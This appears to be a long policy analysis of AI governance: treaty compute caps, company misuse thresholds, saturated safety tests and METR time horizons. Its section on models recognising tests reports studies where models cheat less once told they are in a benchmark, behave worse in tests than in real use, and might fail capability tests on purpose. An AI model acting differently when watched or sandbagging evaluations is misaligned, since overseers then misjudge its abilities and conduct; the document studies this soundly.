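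Barnett then simulated caps on a research group's total operations and on the speed of its hardware, and counted how many innovations would have stayed within each. About half would have met even the GPT-2 and eight-H100 limits, so Barnett concludes that only very tight restrictions would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft would let researchers use 16 H100s without monitoring, twice the hardware allowed in the stricter simulation. Its ban also applies to each training run separately, so a team could still run many small experiments.

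The study probably understates how much a cap would prevent, because it omits failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed companies. It also gives every innovation equal weight. Compute use per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, excluding innovations that need almost no operations. A fixed cap would then restrict research more each year, even as it allowed researchers to build more capable models.

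Scarcity could also change what researchers look for. With little compute, they would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and favour methods that suit small models, the methods that most undermine a cap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether blocking access to compute would speed up algorithmic progress. Progress under a cap could therefore be slower or faster than it has been historically, and forecasts should use a range of rates. If the cap cut the rate from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, the periods in the slow column would double. At 1.5-fold, roughly what experiments on small language models imply for 2012 to 2023, a single H100 would need ten years.

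Scher and colleagues' draft bans research on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on better AI chips, rather than relying on the cap to slow this work. They argue that if only compute is limited, more efficient training can still increase capabilities, and that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone produced a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to about two years of normal progress. They think a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and officials could interview them. *The Closing Window* warns that the ban would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

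### Objections and replies

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid many harmless models along with the dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI, but they would let people keep using existing models and would allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. They also set the hardware limit high enough to spare hobbyists. These measures answer the objection less well as the cap falls. After three years of 3-fold annual gains, the level at which runs need permission would fall from 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about four days. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable even if possible, and cite this as a reason to restrict research early.

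Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to impose a cap until a model proves dangerous, though waiting would let governments avoid these costs for now. They say that nobody can predict which training run will produce such a model, and that a cap on training no longer suffices once one exists. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. *The Closing Window* adds that the best open models fit into about a terabyte, and that there is no known way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. The MIRI draft allows free use of existing models because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially. Models have improved a great deal since, so a coalition starting today would first have to check whether this is still true.

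National security critics doubt that arms control suits AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, and that China, which is behind in models and hardware, would gain if everyone else slowed down. The first argument only partly applies to these drafts, because they count chips and operations, and the institute itself describes the contest as one over inputs such as compute and chip factories. The second is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, and reply that a race to superintelligence is worse for both countries, which will persuade only governments that already take the danger very seriously.

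Even a government that joins willingly may later want to leave or cheat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Each side keeps its promise only if the other would catch a secret project in time to respond. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. If compute doubles every six months during the pause, it would need only 5.7 months after two years. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These numbers are illustrative because they depend on assumed national payoffs.

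The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives governments reasons to stay in it. Only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and violators would face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. The draft would leave existing chips in use. Destroying them could force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but Scher and colleagues judge that this would not clearly justify losing the chips' benefits.

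Growth in the stock of chips can also make a failed pause worse than no pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a commentary on another proposal for a negotiated pause, warns that if the pause ends without having made AI safer, the accumulated compute could let development restart faster and more dangerously than before. The commentary still considers a simple slowdown probably better than nothing. A cap on training compute does not prevent this build-up, because companies could keep buying chips to run existing models. The MIRI draft would let the executive council limit chip production as well, which would slow both the build-up and Gan's clock.

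## Company thresholds for cyber and biological misuse

The leading AI companies' safety policies rely mostly on capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe the point at which a model could seriously help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they intend to have in place by then. The companies set these thresholds at different levels, and each can rewrite its own policy. Even if the wording stays the same, a model just below the threshold can do more harm as more attackers use it or as attacks get cheaper.

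### Capability or harm

The table paraphrases the misuse thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Cyberattacks | Known biological or chemical weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
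| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack by itself | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering by itself |
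| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend only on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, which also varies with how many people would attack, how well their targets can defend themselves and how much damage each attack does. Suppose a model can break into a company's network by itself, but most companies already use similar models to repair the flaws it exploits. The model meets OpenAI's High threshold but may add too little harm to meet Google DeepMind's. The harm threshold is also harder for outsiders to check, because Google DeepMind doesn't give a figure for "severe scale".

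*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the three policies and gives an example from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced the same month, completed the attack in six of ten attempts but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, since its policy leaves it free to do more than the text requires, but it could have dropped them without breaking a commitment tied to a cyber threshold.

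### Changes since the comparison

Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 but used versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies that the companies had already replaced. Anthropic's old threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. In April 2026, the company acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. Since May, the threshold has covered only models that can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit.

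The new wording requires more capability but less harm than the old wording, which required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The revision formally loosens the threshold for a model such as Claude Opus 4.7, which arguably met the old wording, but it changed little in practice because Anthropic had never treated the model as having crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind kept its existing misuse levels and added a lower one for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The new level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not cyberattacks. A model that reaches it needs safeguards and a risk assessment. Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) only at the higher level.

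OpenAI has now had to apply its upper cyber threshold, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic activity, including during training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It planned to give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

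The Critical threshold had been in place for well over a year, but OpenAI settled much of what the threshold required only once the company had a model that might meet it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, complains that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising the framework and puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 percent. (OpenAI says Astra played no part in that breach.) That much extra computing suggests that the threshold did constrain the company, unless it would have monitored such a powerful model anyway.

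### Converting thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues convert differently worded thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each kind of attack j, they calculate

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j,

where N_j is the number of attempts a year, P_j is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h_j is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without AI, summed over all kinds of attack. They then multiply by a factor s for how openly the developer releases the model. Ordinary public access has a factor of 1, and a release with open weights has a factor of 2.

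Their cyber example starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this sum among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A model like Mythos Preview then adds 10 percent more attempts, which succeed 60 percent of the time:

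5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The table gives the same calculation for every kind of attack, with the four most sophisticated kinds combined in one row.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
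| Simple malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Most sophisticated attacks | 3,272 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
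| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

Releasing open weights doubles the annual total to $135.8 billion. The total falls to $39.3 billion with safety filters on public access, $0.32 billion with access only for vetted customers, and less than $0.01 billion with internal use only. Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. The comparison is loose because that threshold applies to a single incident, while their totals add up a year of mostly small crimes. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what ordinary public access gives them.

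Only the $500 billion total and the 60 percent success rate are based directly on outside evidence. The success rate comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs as illustrations, including the numbers of attempts, the harm per success and the release factors. They adjusted the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from phishing and fraud is an assumption as well. Even the 60 percent is doubtful, because they get 8.4 percent when they multiply separate estimates for each phase of such an attack.

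They are most confident that ordinary public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion threshold. This conclusion holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, or if defenders' use of AI cancels all the added harm in the first four rows. But with both changes and the 8.4 percent success rate, the total falls below the threshold, to about $0.55 billion.

The calculation may also be too low, because it assumes that existing attackers become no more successful with AI. If their success rates in the first six rows rose to those of the extra attempts, AI would add another $96.5 billion.

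### The harm a threshold still permits

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold for all companies, under which a model needs stronger safeguards once it can reliably be shown to complete the whole simulated attack at least sometimes. They estimate that public access to a model that never completes it would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, nearly all of it from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms. The threshold permits that harm because it requires no extra safeguards for such a model.

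The permitted harm can grow without any change to the threshold or the model. If AI agents became cheaper to run and attackers made twice as many extra attempts, the permitted harm would rise to $99.8 billion, but the model's test score would stay the same. The dollar figures are rough, but any threshold based only on capability has this weakness, because the number of attackers and the damage they do can both change after the company sets it.

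A threshold that depends on harm, like Google DeepMind's, avoids the problem in principle. As attackers become more numerous, a less capable model can cross it, so the permitted harm stays roughly constant. But this works only if the company keeps updating its estimates of attackers and defences, and the cyber example shows how much those estimates depend on judgement. OpenAI's wording is easier to check but needs regular revision to keep the permitted harm constant.

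### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a usable figure for biological weapons. Researchers can correct a bad estimate about cybercrime because cybercrime leaves records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can give their best guesses, but there are no past attacks to check those guesses against.

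Of these terms, AI affects the success rate most directly. Anterola and colleagues calculate this rate by dividing an attack into stages, from planning and obtaining materials to delivery and avoiding detection, and multiplying the chances of getting through each. AI already helps a lot with planning, which depends largely on information. Laboratory skill and physical work remain the main obstacles, although automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design may be reducing them.

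No existing test covers the whole sequence, still separates the best models, and has been independently confirmed. The closest substitute is Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps experts, but outsiders can't repeat them. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance, and for Opus 4.6 it was slightly lower. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise.

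Anterola and colleagues can therefore only outline a future threshold. It would apply when AI raises the overall chance of success by some fixed factor, such as two, and the gain comes from the stages that require physical work or practical skill. They exclude gains in planning because they think these leave the overall chance unchanged, but under their formula, tripling the chance of getting through the planning stage triples the chance of the whole attack succeeding, however hard the other stages are. Even an increase from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000 matters if the attack could kill millions. They are right that better models can't add much to planning once AI has made it easy.

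Even if such a threshold worked, it would miss some attacks that are catastrophic under SB 53. The law's cutoff is 50 deaths or serious injuries, far below the mass casualties the companies mainly had in mind. Google DeepMind's new level for significant harm may close part of this gap.

### Anthropic's revisions

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, listed the automation of sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk. Anthropic had not yet defined a threshold or safeguards for it because neither was clear. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026, removed the category without defining either, less than two months before Mythos Preview. The changelog gives no specific reason for the removal.

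Anthropic has also narrowed a safeguard without changing the threshold that triggers it. In May 2025, the same month it began treating Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold for known weapons, it stopped requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change still reduced the protection required when a model crosses that threshold.

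In a much larger change, the February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't. For known weapons, it still commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. For new weapons, it recommends that companies be able to withstand well-funded attackers, roughly level 4 on a security scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself commits to extending protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses of its models.

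Anthropic says the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Anterola and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that one company's weaker conditions pressure the rest to match them. They want a common minimum that outsiders can check. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to regulate all leading developers.

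The disagreement is mainly about what a company should do before such regulation exists. A promise to pause is easy to keep while rivals are equally careful, and matters most when they are not. Anthropic made an exception for that case, which removed much of the promise's value. The old promise was not unusual. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that eight of twelve company policies included conditions for halting development and nine included conditions for halting deployment.

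SB 53 does little to prevent such revisions because it holds a developer only to its own framework, not to a shared standard. That framework may also be a different document from the company's main policy. Anthropic handles the law's specific definitions in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber offence and weapons.

### Clauses tied to rivals

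All three companies also consider their rivals' conduct. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The article links the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly and notes that critics had already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards.

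Google DeepMind may consider whether a rival's public model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards, because releasing its own model would then be less likely to add much risk. It may also lower its recommended security against theft if comparable public models have weaker security. The company argues that many safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

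Anthropic can make a similar argument about the risk its models add, but its board and an independent trust must approve any decision in which that argument plays a major role. The company must also describe its rivals' safeguards and acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

Anthropic promises to delay a model if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors if all of them can make such a case. These two promises apply only to models that meet its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help someone build a weapon but didn't meet that threshold would not trigger them. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay a model.

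The misuse thresholds often have fixed baselines. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI, OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes access only to the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore can't drop below one of these thresholds just because rivals have released something similar. But the clauses let a company include its rivals' models in the baseline when it decides which safeguards are sufficient.

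In the cyber example, public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm compared with a world without AI. Suppose a second company releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, and attackers don't care which one they use. The second model adds almost no harm compared with a world that already has the first. Each company can then point to the other's model to justify its own weak safeguards, while attackers still cause the full $67.9 billion of harm.

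The companies' argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest when the rival's model has open weights, because nobody can recall the copies and a closed model of the same ability adds little to what attackers already have. It is much weaker when the rival's model is also closed, because the rival could still strengthen its safeguards or a government could order it to. A company that relaxes its own safeguards in the meantime makes both less likely.

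## Evaluation thresholds when models outgrow the tests

A company that promises stronger safeguards for models with a dangerous capability needs to tell which models have it. Usually it chooses a test and a threshold score in advance. It treats a model that scores below the threshold as lacking the capability, and gives a model that scores above it closer scrutiny or the stronger safeguards. This works as long as most models score below the threshold. Once every new model scores above it, the strictness of the policy depends on what the company does without the test.

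### What a pass and a fail can show

Developers usually make a test easier than the harmful act it stands for, because giving a model hacking puzzles is cheaper and safer than letting it attack a real company. A model that can't solve the puzzles almost certainly can't carry out the attack, so failing is good evidence that it lacks the capability. Passing is weaker evidence that it has the capability, because a real attack requires more than solving puzzles.

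Bayes' rule shows how the evidence fades:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | capable) / P(result | not capable).

Suppose that 95 percent of models with the dangerous capability pass the test, as do 10 percent of models without it. A fail multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18. A year later, models have improved, and 90 percent of those without the capability also pass. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the company learns almost nothing from a pass.

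Models can outgrow a test quickly. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. FrontierMath isn't a safety test, but a safety test with the same history would have gone from ruling out every model to ruling out hardly any in fourteen months, in which time a company testing every six months would have used it three times.

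### What developers do when a test stops working

When a model outgrows a test, its developer can assume the capability is present, rely on judgement, or build a harder test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests no longer helped to rule out that it had reached the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey instead. None of the 16 respondents thought three months of work on better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The model had also saturated the company's cyber tests, and Anthropic planned to build harder ones.

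The same month, OpenAI chose differently and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as meeting its High threshold for cyber capability, applying the matching safeguards. The system card says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra in August.

These defaults affect stringency differently. If a developer assumes the worst whenever a test is inconclusive, saturation makes its policy stricter, because safeguards then apply to models that may not need them. If it relies on judgement, the policy is as strict as the people judging. A survey of staff who use the model every day probably captures things that a benchmark misses. But the sixteen respondents are a small sample, work for the company that wants to release the model, and have to imagine improvements nobody has made yet.

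Outsiders also find a judgement harder to check than a score. METR's evaluators could publish their main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR tries to build a scale that lasts longer than a single benchmark. It gives models tasks of very different lengths, measured by how long a human expert takes, and reports a *50 percent time horizon*, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is a measure of difficulty, and that models usually finish several times faster than people.

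For most tasks in its earlier suites, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the task with the same instructions as the model, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It ran each model six times on each task, checked the runs for cheating and fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

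The result depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected some of the old ones, and remeasured several models. The table shows 50 percent horizons in minutes, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
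| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

A policy requiring safeguards at a horizon of three hours would have exempted GPT-5 under the old suite but covered it under the new one. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one.

The intervals for the best models are wide because the tests are saturated. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate drops to half, and evaluators have to extend the curve beyond most of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test couldn't have ruled out that this model had reached a 24-hour trigger, because the central estimate is half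 the trigger but the upper end of the interval is nearly three times as high. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest measured horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. If specialists can misjudge a year's progress by this much, a company choosing a test today can easily misjudge how long that test will remain useful.

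### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR released a new task suite that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

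The longer tasks restore some room at the top of the scale, but the scale is less firmly grounded because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Timing three experts on each of thirty week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled work. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the same exercise would take 36,000 hours a year later. If each expert did one task at a time for ten months, the timing alone would last longer than two and a half doublings of the horizon.

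An expert could finish about four ten-week tasks in those ten months, so METR would need more than twenty experts to cover all ninety attempts. By the time the results were ready, the tested models would no longer be the best.

Errors in the human times matter more for a trigger set at a number of hours than for one based on the pace of progress. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

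Capability can also grow unevenly when the doubling time is constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A company that sets its warning level at a tenth of the dangerous horizon would get very little warning in the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, and much more above it.

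The open-ended tasks are further from saturation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may be closing, since Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Models that could write good tests would make saturation much easier to deal with, but developers can't count on that yet.

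These tasks would make poor triggers for now because there are only a few of them and people have to grade the answers, so a company could dispute a result it didn't like. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, said that such tasks are harder to study "and especially to quantify". The capabilities METR can measure well are thus the ones for which it has few tasks left that models fail.

METR's time horizons may also be a weaker guide to real work than they appear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results using a capability index. At an 80 percent success rate, the internal horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and the extrapolated ones are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score,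 while office work is neither. Even so, a trigger set in hours on METR's scale could apply well before a model can do the work the drafters had in mind. Applying a requirement that early is tolerable if it is a precaution, but a bigger problem if it is a ban.

### How often to test again

A test result applies to the model as it was when tested, so policies also need rules for repeating the test. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count in which nine of twelve company policies set requirements for how often to evaluate models.

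Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from post-training and better tools. Its safety buffer was meant to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. A model just below the warning level could then increase its effective compute fourfold before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much to reach that capability.

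This arithmetic assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute, with no jump inside the buffer, and that post-training adds little between tests. The second assumption looks doubtful given the 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler cite. Even a fivefold gain would use up most of a sixfold buffer, which is presumably why Anthropic also had a calendar rule.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different multiples in their first frameworks. The table converts all three multiples into months at two rates of growth. The slower rate combines a fivefold annual increase in training compute with a threefold gain in efficiency, and the faster rate assumes a tenfold gain in efficiency.

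| Rise in effective compute that called for a new test | Months between tests at 15-fold growth a year | Months between tests at 50-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Such a rule makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up, provided the company can measure effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month rule with one based on six months of accumulated post-training improvements. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the fourfold trigger and committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

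At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute rises 3.9-fold in six months, so the new schedule is about as demanding as the old trigger. At 50-fold growth it rises 7.1-fold, which exceeds the original buffer. The calendar rule is easier for outsiders to check, but it becomes looser as progress accelerates. Anthropic also tests major new models before release, which reduces the effect of this loosening. The interval matters most for models it uses only internally and for improvements it makes to models after testing.

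### Computing budget and tools

A model's score also depends on how much computing it may use during the test and on its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR limits the tokens and time for each run, then checks whether the model had enough. When it moved to new testing software in January, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Much of this could be noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old software.

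Extra attempts can raise a score too. If a model succeeds on 10 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.9^n,

which is 65 percent for ten attempts. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked cares about the second figure. The formula exaggerates the effect if some tasks are simply beyond the model. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, its score for a single attempt would be 50 percent, and even unlimited retries could raise it only to about 67.

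A fixed test budget makes a threshold looser over time. As computing gets cheaper, users can afford more attempts and longer reasoning than the company allowed in the test, and outside developers build better scaffolds for a model already on sale. The company could retest old models with current tools, or report scores at several levels of spending and extrapolate to what a well-funded attacker could afford. Both cost more than a single run, and extrapolation requires some of the judgement that a fixed score was meant to avoid.

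Scoring can also overstate a model's ability. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and that passed its automatic tests. More computing may therefore help a model pass the tests without improving its real work as much.

### Models that recognise a test

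A score is also misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a METR study from November 2026, AI agents explored 19 tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (alignment) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The worst case for a capability threshold would be a model that fails on purpose, because the company would then assume it lacks an ability it has. Most of the recent evidence, however, is about how models behave rather than whether they hide what they can do.

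peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's models in a situation that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a drop that large would make a conduct test look far more reassuring than it should.

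OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result fairly well, since the added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

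Because the direction varies, a company can't subtract a fixed amount from its scores. It has to measure the effect for each model and test, which developers have only started to do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that the model had internally recognised a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card hardly estimates whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

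OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between model behavior in tests and in real use. This is probably the best available check on how a model behaves, but it needs records of real use, which a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release a new model. Internal use can provide some records earlier, but only once the model is already in use inside the company.

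## Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress

A company can partly avoid the problem of saturated tests by measuring how fast its models improve. Anthropic does this in its threshold for automated AI research, in the policy version that took effect in July 2026. As paraphrased in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research and development (R&D), and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that work rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

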